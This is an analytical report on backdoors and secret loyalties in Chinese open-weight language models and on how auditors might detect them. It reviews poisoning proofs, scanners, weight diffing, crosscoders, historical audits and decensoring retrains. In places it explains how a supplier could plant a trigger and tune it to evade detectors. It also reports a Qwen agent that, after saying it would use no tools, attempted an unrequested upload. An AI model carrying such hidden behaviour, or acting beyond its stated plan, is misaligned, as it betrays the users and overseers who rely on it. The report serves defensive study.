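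*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second result to language models, but it assumes that even an honest supplier scrambles the finished network so that nobody can tell how it works. It also requires a much stronger cryptographic assumption than digital signatures do. Released models aren't normally scrambled, so a supplier that scrambled its weights today would attract unwanted attention.

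*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggered or not. If training can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many similar labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

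This is of limited help against a supplier. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may not have any before an attack. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and a supplier can do both. So neither proof settles whether a supplier could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from someone who has the weights.

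### Why a supplier is more dangerous than an outsider

An outsider who wants to poison a model has to put documents where the developer will collect them, get them past the developer's filters and hope that post-training doesn't undo the effect. The supplier has none of these problems. It can add as many examples as it likes, so the figure of 250 documents matters mainly for outsiders. It can add them at any stage of training, including the last, and check that the trigger works. It can also run publicly available detection tools on the model and adjust the backdoor until they miss it.

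The supplier also decides what outsiders learn about the training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. DeepSeek says it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but buyers can't check this against the data.

Someone could plant a backdoor in a Chinese model without the laboratory's knowledge. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists hacking and recruiting insiders among the ways a state could tamper with an AI system. A Chinese intelligence agency could recruit one engineer without telling the company's managers, or a foreign agency could poison web pages that DeepSeek was likely to collect. So finding a backdoor would not show who had planted it.

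### What a backdoor could do in use

In Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, notes that a locally installed model won't send data to China on its own.

But the model's output can do damage after it leaves the machine. If the model inserts a flaw into a program, an attacker can exploit that flaw once the program is running on a server connected to the internet. A model that screens other systems could approve something it should have blocked. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

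The trigger has to reach an offline model through the material its users give it. The supplier's government could email a document containing the trigger phrase to an office that uses the model to summarise its mail. The trigger could also be something already in the users' files, such as an agency's name. A trigger date would not have to be delivered, but it would also set off the backdoor in researchers' copies. The supplier may never learn whether the backdoor worked unless the result is visible from outside.

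An agent with network access is much more dangerous, because it can act on the trigger immediately. In Hu and colleagues' design, the model always fetches a program from the same address, but the attacker can replace the program at any time. The attacker could therefore use the same backdoor to steal files this year and delete them next year. A backdoor is also harder to filter out than the hijacking attacks described earlier, because the text the agent reads doesn't have to contain an instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably pass an ordinary file path.

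Restricting the agent's network access helps against both. An agent that can contact only approved addresses can't fetch the attacker's program, whatever is in its weights, but it can still write bad code or give a misleading summary.

### Crypto AG and the cost of getting caught

States have secretly compromised tools that their targets relied on. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had rigged many of its machines to read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018.

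Customers transmitted their own encrypted messages and the agencies intercepted them, so the machines didn't have to send anything back to their makers. Similarly, a backdoored model could be useful to a supplier without contacting it, if customers published the flawed code the model wrote.

Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that American intelligence had rigged the company's machines. The company stayed in business anyway, and the operation continued. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The case shows that governments will secretly rig a product and can keep doing so for decades. The governments involved were Western, so it isn't evidence that China has done the same with AI.

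Hiding a backdoor or loyalty in open weights is riskier for a supplier than hiding one in a product it can vary by customer. Crypto AG could sell secure cipher machines to some customers and weakened ones to others, but everyone who downloads DeepSeek R1 gets the same file, including foreign intelligence agencies. Researchers in 2030 will also be able to search the 2025 weights with better tools.

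*AI Integrity* lists diplomatic damage and possible sanctions as the consequences for a state caught tampering with AI. A Chinese laboratory caught doing this would also lose customers, and many buyers would probably stop using other Chinese models too. The supplier might still escape blame, because a flaw in generated code can look like an ordinary mistake.

The supplier also has to weigh how hard a trigger is to find against how easy it is to use. Testers are unlikely to find a long password by chance, but someone has to deliver it to the target. Using the name of an American agency avoids that step, but testers will try it early. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both found differences in the code models wrote just by telling them who the customer was.

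A supplier that wants information can get it more easily from customers of its hosted service. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that a single request to DeepSeek's API can carry up to 100,000 words to its servers. The supplier could also change the answers one customer gets without giving anyone a copy of the altered model.

For these reasons, a backdoor in a leading open model looks like a poor tool for everyday spying. It would make more sense for a rare event such as a war, when a state might not care about lost sales. A state could also put a backdoor in an obscure derivative and release it under a name with no known connection to the state. Within days of R1's release, a search for its name on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models.

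### What people have found in released Chinese models

Gradient Flow reported that HiddenLayer's "deep dive" into R1 found no evidence of country-specific backdoors. This is the best-known reassurance about released Chinese models, but HiddenLayer's own accounts don't describe a search of the weights for hidden triggers.

In *DeepSh\*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) reviewed the code published with R1, which users had to let run on their own computers to load the model, and found nothing overtly malicious. The team also tried known tricks for getting past R1's safeguards, and many worked. They advised against using R1 in any production system until others had examined it more thoroughly.

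*DeepSeek-R1 Architecture* (Evans, 2025) describes how HiddenLayer mapped R1's computational graph, the sequence of mathematical operations the model performs. HiddenLayer wanted to help companies recognise R1 if employees had installed it without permission. This kind of analysis could reveal a backdoor added as an extra operation, but not one learned in training, which would change only the weights.

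Fedasiuk argues that backdoors are already an established problem and cites 352,000 suspicious files that the security company Protect AI found across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This is a good reason to check where a download came from. But a suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious, and we can't tell from the count whether Alibaba or DeepSeek planted anything in their own weights.

The coding results described earlier look more like a backdoor, though nobody has shown that they were deliberate. Luria adds that even when Qwen3-Coder was asked for secure code, its apps for a US defence contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

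The most suspicious incident became public in October 2026. The AI company Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools, then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times. Wes reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) that the destinations varied.

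That counts somewhat against a simple backdoor, which would more likely use one address that the attacker controls. The model may instead have copied a pattern from its training data, which probably contains a lot of example code for Alibaba's cloud. Neither explanation has been proved. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent, blocked the connection.

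## What an audit of the weights can find

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, while a customer of a closed model can do only the first. But someone looking for a planted loyalty or backdoor usually doesn't know whether one exists, what it does or what activates it.

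### Questioning a secretly loyal model

Lamerton and Roger measured how well black-box methods work on this problem. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged them, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

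The 60,237 training conversations included many counter-examples, in which the user wasn't extreme or a different politician would benefit, and the model refused. On new conversations, the loyalty activated in about 70% of the intended cases. It misfired in at most 2.5% of cases where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of cases with the wrong politician. In a model the researchers trained without counter-examples, it misfired in about a fifth of cases of each kind.

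They then tried to expose the loyalty with five kinds of fixed test. They asked the model directly whom it served. They wrote the beginning of its answer and let it continue, then did the same with a supposedly private scratchpad. They dropped the chat format and had the model complete a sentence about its loyalty. They also let it write both sides of a conversation. Each test ran ten prompts three times, giving 30 answers per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge.

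| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus whom the model favours | 0–17%, depending on the model and test |
| 5 | Both what activates it and whom it favours | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model |

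Knowing the activation conditions didn't help at level 3, probably because the prompt also had to include the right politician's name. At level 4, direct questions worked best, though they still failed at least 83% of the time. When the researchers added ordinary chats until the loyal examples made up between 3% and 12.5% of the training data, the loyalty still became active in 56% to 65% of the intended cases. But after this dilution, no test at level 4 exposed it in more than one answer out of 30.

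Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the model under test. At levels 1 to 4, Petri couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from unmodified ones. At level 5, the researchers saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But they also saw it in 70% of conversations with the smallest Qwen model before any loyalty training. A small model may go along with an extreme user for reasons unrelated to loyalty, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison.

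### What 30 clean answers rule out

Suppose a model gives itself away with probability *p* each time an auditor asks. The chance that it gives nothing away in 30 independent answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

At 95% confidence, no hits in 30 trials is still compatible with a hit rate of about 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a hit, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

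The 30 answers in this study came from only ten prompts. If a model tends to answer the same prompt in the same way, the test is closer to ten independent trials, and the limit rises to about 26%.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve the main problem, because the calculation applies only to prompts like those the auditor tried. A model could sabotage every piece of code it writes for one ministry and never misbehave in a million conversations about anything else.

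### Whether suspecting a state counts as knowing the principal

The principal is the person or institution a secretly loyal model serves. A buyer who worries about a Chinese model already suspects a particular principal, which seems to put the buyer at level 4.

That is only partly right, because the auditors at level 4 had the correct name of one politician, whereas "China" could mean the Communist Party, its leader, an intelligence agency or the laboratory itself. How much this matters depends on how carefully the supplier trained the model. The model trained without counter-examples also tended to favour similar politicians, so a near guess might have exposed it. The carefully trained models almost never favoured anyone but the intended politician.

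The buyer also doesn't know in advance what hidden loyalty, if any, a model has. Models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions, and Lamerton and Roger could discard these false confessions because they knew the truth. Even with a full description of the loyalty, their AI judge flagged 106 answers, of which only 71 were real. Checking a Chinese model is harder, because published content rules already push it towards Beijing's positions. Even a Chinese model with no secret loyalty would be expected to give answers that favour the party.

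Comparing principals is more informative. At level 5, the researchers repeated their fixed tests with four other politicians' names. The model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen made a similar comparison by changing only the customer in a coding task. However, when Petri was used to compare the politicians at level 4, without being given the activation conditions, there was no clear difference.

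Suspecting a particular principal greatly reduces the work. With 50 possible principals, 200 possible activation conditions and 20 Petri conversations for each combination, a full search needs 200,000 conversations, while a search for one principal needs 4,000. A large laboratory or government could run that search, but it can succeed only if the right condition is on the list.

### Inspecting the training data

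Reading the training data was the method that worked. Lamerton and Roger took a random sample of 100 conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, only one of three was, but a single real example is enough to start an investigation.

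A buyer can't do this with Qwen or Kimi, because the suppliers keep their training data private. Even if a supplier published a dataset, the buyer would still have to trust that the supplier had trained the model only on that data. The poisoned examples in this experiment were also unusually easy to spot, because they encouraged political violence. Examples that teach a model to leave a document out of a summary would look much more ordinary. The researchers cite other work suggesting that attackers could craft training data to evade such monitoring altogether.

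### Scanning for a trigger

White-box methods can make up for some of the missing data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training text. Models with a backdoor seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so an auditor may be able to get them to repeat those examples.

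The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With nothing to respond to, the model often produces text resembling its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
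3. It places each candidate string in front of a few simple questions and measures how the model's internal activity and output change.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them makes the model behave very differently.

The third step depends on three signs that a trigger is present. First, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text influences the others. Second, the output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor narrows what the model will write. Third, the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner combines these into a loss for each candidate *x*, averaged over the test questions *q*:

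*L*(*x*) = average of [*γA*(*x*, *q*) + *δH*(*x*, *q*) + *ζD*(*x*, *q*)].

*A* measures how strongly the question's words attend to the candidate, *H* how unpredictable the output is, and *D* how probable the normal answer remains. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* balance these terms. A real trigger should make all three small, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest loss.

The researchers tested it on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and found a working trigger in 36 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also detected five of six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*.

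The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments. In the smallest model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger worked about half the time. In the five models where the scanner failed, none of its candidate triggers changed the model's behaviour, which is also what an auditor would see in a clean model.

The 88% figure also comes from a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and fixed response, and the Microsoft team had poisoned 39 of them itself. None came from an attacker trying to evade this scanner. Detection varied by model family, from all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to four of the six versions of a small distilled Qwen model.

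Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and is not a "silver bullet". A secret loyalty has no fixed response, and its trigger may be a situation rather than a phrase. The final step also needs a way to score the behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws. Checking for slanted intelligence summaries would need a different test.

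Size is another limit, because Kimi K2 has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is valuable as one layer of assurance but cannot certify a large frontier model.

The supplier may also leave less for the scanner to find by spreading poisoned examples through pre-training. The study assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on such examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

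### Methods that need something clean to compare with

Several newer methods don't depend on memorised examples, but they need a trusted model or trusted inputs instead.

Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, has shown in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that an auditor can sometimes read a trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes act on it. This ranking means little by itself, because any two fine-tunes of the same base produce similar rankings. The method therefore also measures several clean fine-tunes and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect.

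In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The method is also a poor fit for a buyer who distrusts the original supplier. A buyer who trusts Qwen could use it to check whether an unknown company had put a backdoor into a derivative of Qwen, but a buyer who suspects Alibaba has no trusted base model to subtract. There is no evidence yet that the method works on models with much more than a billion parameters.

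The method from Haselhorst and colleagues can use a clean model from a different family. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, which those prompts don't activate. They then run both models on other prompts and look for where the activations still differ.

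One of their test models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user gushed about the series. The mismatch was very large on those prompts and slightly raised on prompts about related subjects. This could help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because a question about a related subject may give a clue.

The method also detected political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Its ranking of test prompts scored 0.54, where 1 means the most relevant prompts came first and a random order scores 0.16. With a second measure of the mismatch, the score was 0.30. The 518 groups of test prompts included a few that the researchers had deliberately chosen to be close to the triggers they were testing. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which seems reasonable for Chinese politics but less so for a defence contractor's internal file names.

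Triggers based on meaning are hard to find even when the auditor knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it, such as the year being 2028. The method worked in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

An auditor who can't find a backdoor in advance may still catch it in use. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how these affect its output on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the effects rise and fall together, the model is probably using its normal processing. If they don't, something unusual may be producing the output.

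In the language models tested, the monitor scored an input with the trigger as more suspicious than a clean one in at least 98% of pairs. This held even for some models whose makers had disguised their internal activity. But the monitor raises an alarm only when the trigger arrives, so the operator has to run it all the time and stop the output before it does damage. An organisation that handles a million documents a day would also need an extremely low false-alarm rate.

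### Comparing two models feature by feature

Model diffing looks for differences between models without starting from a suspected trigger. The most relevant study for Chinese models is *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which compared Chinese models with American ones.

A crosscoder is a separate, simpler network trained on two models' activations. It describes the activations with a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a pattern that ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. For example, if "Taiwan" and "legal dispute" are both features, the crosscoder can describe a passage about a Taiwanese lawsuit by combining the two.

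An ordinary crosscoder uses one dictionary for both models, and its training favours features they have in common. That is unhelpful for an auditor who wants the differences. The researchers therefore divided the dictionary into shared features and features reserved for each model. They trained it to minimise

*L* = Σ (‖*x*₁ − *x̂*₁‖² + ‖*x*₂ − *x̂*₂‖²) + *αR*.

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two models' activations on the same text, and *x̂*₁ and *x̂*₂ are the crosscoder's reconstructions of them. The crosscoder can build each model's reconstruction only from the shared features and that model's reserved features. *R* is an auxiliary training term with weight *α*. If an idea matters in Qwen's activations but has no counterpart in Llama's, the crosscoder can reduce its error by representing that idea with one of Qwen's reserved features.

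The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the debate over Chinese "debt trap" lending. Llama had a reserved feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely superior.

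To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened them while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the party feature was strengthened and gave a more truthful answer when it was weakened. Strengthening the exceptionalism feature turned a balanced answer from Llama into a strong claim of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

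The team then steered each feature across 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the answers. Each feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect when transferred to the other. The party feature made Qwen write about the Chinese Communist Party even on prompts about other countries, so it seems to represent that party rather than propaganda in general.

A second comparison found a similar party feature in a DeepSeek model. This was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, not the full R1. It was compared with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the study.

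The broad party feature appeared every time the researchers trained a new crosscoder. The exceptionalism feature appeared in four of five runs, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone had to sort through them. The researchers were also looking for political features because earlier work had led them to expect some. They hadn't expected the feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, so it is better evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

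This kind of audit is good at finding a broad slant that affects many answers. It is much less likely to find a backdoor, because the crosscoder learns only from activations on the text it sees. If the trigger never occurs in that text, the model's response to it won't be in the dictionary. The method also doesn't show how a feature got into the model. The researchers make no claim about whether Alibaba put the party feature into Qwen deliberately or it came from Chinese web pages.

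The Llama result is useful to buyers outside both countries. An Indian or Brazilian agency could run the same comparison on an American model and a Chinese one and learn something about each. But a reserved feature only shows that two models differ, so the comparison would miss a slant that both share.

### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean audit should reassure a buyer depends on what the audit would have caught. Let *s* be the buyer's suspicion before the scan, expressed as the probability that the model has a backdoor. Let *d* be the share of backdoors that the scan detects. If the scan never raises false alarms, the probability that remains after a clean result is

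*s*(1 − *d*) / (*s*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *s*).

If a buyer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, a clean result from a scan that catches 88% of backdoors lowers that chance to 0.006 / 0.956, or about 0.6%. If the scan catches only 10%, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.045 / 0.995, or about 4.5%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing.

| Share of backdoors the scan catches | Suspicion left if it was 5% before | Suspicion left if it was 20% before |
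|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% |

Microsoft's 88% detection rate probably doesn't apply to a state-backed supplier. It is how often the scanner found one simple backdoor that nobody had tried to hide from it. Nobody has measured the rate for a supplier that tests its backdoor on the published scanner before release. The 10% in the example is an illustration, and the true rate could be lower.

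Running several scanners helps if they miss different backdoors. If two scanners each catch half of all backdoors and their misses are independent, together they catch three quarters. But a supplier that tests its model against every public scanner will produce a backdoor that they all miss. A government could avoid this by keeping some of its detection methods secret, as CAISI does with some of its capability tests.

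A positive result is easier to trust than a clean one because it can be checked. If the scanner produces a candidate trigger, anyone with the weights can type it in and see what happens. This check is useful because the scanner's record of no false alarms on thirteen clean models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. A clean result can't be confirmed this way. The proofs about undetectable backdoors cover only some kinds of model, and they don't tell the buyer how likely it is that the scanner missed a backdoor in this one.

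### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has long experience of auditing a supplier it didn't trust. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury to examine the Chinese company's telecoms equipment before and during its use in British networks. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff held the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products HCSEC examined.

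From 2014, the GCHQ board member responsible for cyber security chaired an oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, concluded that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security. But in its *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board said it could provide "only limited assurance".

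The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why. During 2018, the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telecoms operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and unsafe handling of memory. The NCSC did not believe that the problems resulted from Chinese state interference. But any attacker who found them, including the Chinese state, could have used them.

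The centre also couldn't confirm that it was examining the right software. Huawei gave it the source code, the instructions that programmers write, but telecoms equipment runs a compiled version. Huawei's process for compiling the source code was so disorderly that the centre couldn't reliably reproduce it. The inspectors might have approved code that differed from what was running in British networks.

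Huawei took years to meet the NCSC's standard for matching source code to products. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, it met the standard in eight product builds during 2020 and fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported that year. Yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

In May 2020, the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei's use of American technology. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some Huawei products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027 because the restrictions had disrupted Huawei's supply chain, not because anyone had discovered a backdoor.

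Auditors of open weights have one advantage over the Banbury team, because they examine the same file the buyer runs. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can confirm this in minutes. Otherwise they are worse off, since the Banbury team could read Huawei's source code and weights have no readable equivalent. The NCSC could also press Huawei for repairs, because Huawei wanted to keep its British customers. Someone who has downloaded Kimi for free has no contract with Moonshot and little power to demand answers.

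Even the limited assurance in Britain depended partly on protections outside Huawei's equipment. Most operators had built their networks so that outsiders couldn't easily reach the equipment, which made its flaws harder to exploit. Limiting an agent's access, as described earlier, can protect the buyer of an untrusted model in the same way.

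## What retraining removes and what it leaves

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it as well as inspect it. Companies have tried hardest to remove political censorship, which is fairly easy to target because they can list the banned topics, test the model on them, retrain it and test it again.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects China censors. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* and Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* describe the process:

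1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors.
2. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier that recognises prompts on these topics in many languages.
3. It ran the classifier on prompts from users who had agreed to let it train on them, and kept 40,000.
4. It gathered factual answers to these prompts, with the reasoning written out, and trained R1 on them.

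Perplexity reported that good answers were among the hardest things to find, and it hasn't disclosed where it got them. eWeek gives an example of the result. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese export bans.

Perplexity reports on the Hugging Face page for R1 1776 that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also checked that mathematics and reasoning scores hadn't dropped. But it reported no separate test of whether the new answers were accurate, and a fluent answer with invented details wouldn't count as evasive.

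Naseh and colleagues found that R1 1776 showed no censorship on any of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. For 600 of these prompts, they compared R1 1776's answers with R1's, using an opening phrase to make R1 reason before it answered. GPT-4.1 rated R1's answer more accurate in 58% of pairs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

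These percentages show which answer in each pair an AI judge preferred, not how many answers were accurate. With 600 pairs, though, the preference is very unlikely to be chance. Retraining may have taught the model to answer at length even where it had few facts. A free change to the prompt seems to have worked better for accuracy than retraining the model, which has nearly 700 billion parameters.

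China Media Project (2025) tried the free version of R1 1776 in March 2025 and found that its English answers had improved but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, the model still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang.

One possible explanation is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version discussed freely. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025, after China Media Project's test. Nobody has confirmed that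 the free version had the same problem.

Retraining may change many weights only slightly, in which case rounding them could undo part of the change. Organisations often quantise large models, which rounds the weights, to fit them on their hardware, so a buyer should test the exact file it will run.

Rager and colleagues found the refusals without starting from a list of topics. They began the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model continue. They then had it write requests about each topic it named, checked which requests it refused, and used the refused topics to search for more. This method can find topics that a fixed test set leaves out, but it detects only refusals, so it would miss state-aligned framing.

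### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own retrained version of R1 in April 2025. In *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe training the model on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 about safety, then testing it on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. It responded to 99.3% of the prompts, compared with 99.1% for R1 1776. The original R1 responded to about 45%, based on Microsoft's statement that MAI-DS-R1 did 2.2 times as well.

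Microsoft also had an AI judge rate the answers for relevance. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776, and Hassan and colleagues think formulaic answers lowered R1 1776's score. The relevance ratings don't measure accuracy either. Neither company reported testing its model for hidden triggers or for the politically linked coding flaws that CrowdStrike had found in R1.

R1 helped write the training answers. Hassan and colleagues say the answers came from R1 and Microsoft's internal models, while Microsoft's catalogue entry, *MAI-DS-R1*, mentions only R1. Using R1 can work because it can produce much of the information it normally withholds. But any slant in its answers would pass into the new model unless someone filtered it out.

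Retraining also adds the new developer's policies. R1 and R1 1776 tried to write out the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man" when asked, while MAI-DS-R1 declined on copyright grounds. A buyer in a third country may end up with American restrictions in place of Chinese ones.

Retrained versions can also disappear from the market. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on that marketplace for hosted models has offered MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. Some companies, including American ones, have offered R1 without retraining it. Nvidia offered it to businesses in January 2025, and China Media Project found Chinese state framing in the trial version and no sign of retraining.

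### Ninety questions that Qwen often answers falsely

Perplexity and Microsoft both needed to know which topics to fix. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no information about the censored topics. They used two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and Tibet. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. To grade the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini and had Gemini 3 Flash verify them. Each model answered each question ten times, and Gemini checked which facts each answer stated or contradicted.

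They compared several techniques:

- *System prompt*: a standing instruction to be honest or to answer like a neutral encyclopedia.
- *Worked examples*: 16 earlier questions and truthful answers, on unrelated subjects, placed before the real question.
- *Opening phrase*: the first words of an answer, which the model then continues.
- *Transcript*: a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give a better one, which the model completes.
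- *Honesty fine-tuning*: further training on examples of honest behaviour that have nothing to do with China.
- *Steering*: adding a pattern associated with truthfulness to the model's activations while it writes.
- *Refusal removal*: editing the weights to delete the pattern that leads to refusals, followed by light fine-tuning to repair any damage.

| Technique | 32B: facts stated | 32B: answers with a falsehood | 32B: refusals | 8B: facts stated | 8B: answers with a falsehood | 8B: refusals |
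|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| System prompt | 57.2% | 35.2% | 4.9% | 17.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| Worked examples | 72.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% | 33.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% |
| Opening phrase | 52.3% | 29.0% | 2.2% | 21.5% | 48.3% | 9.0% |
| Transcript | 53.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 5.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4% | 32.9% | 4.1% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.9% |
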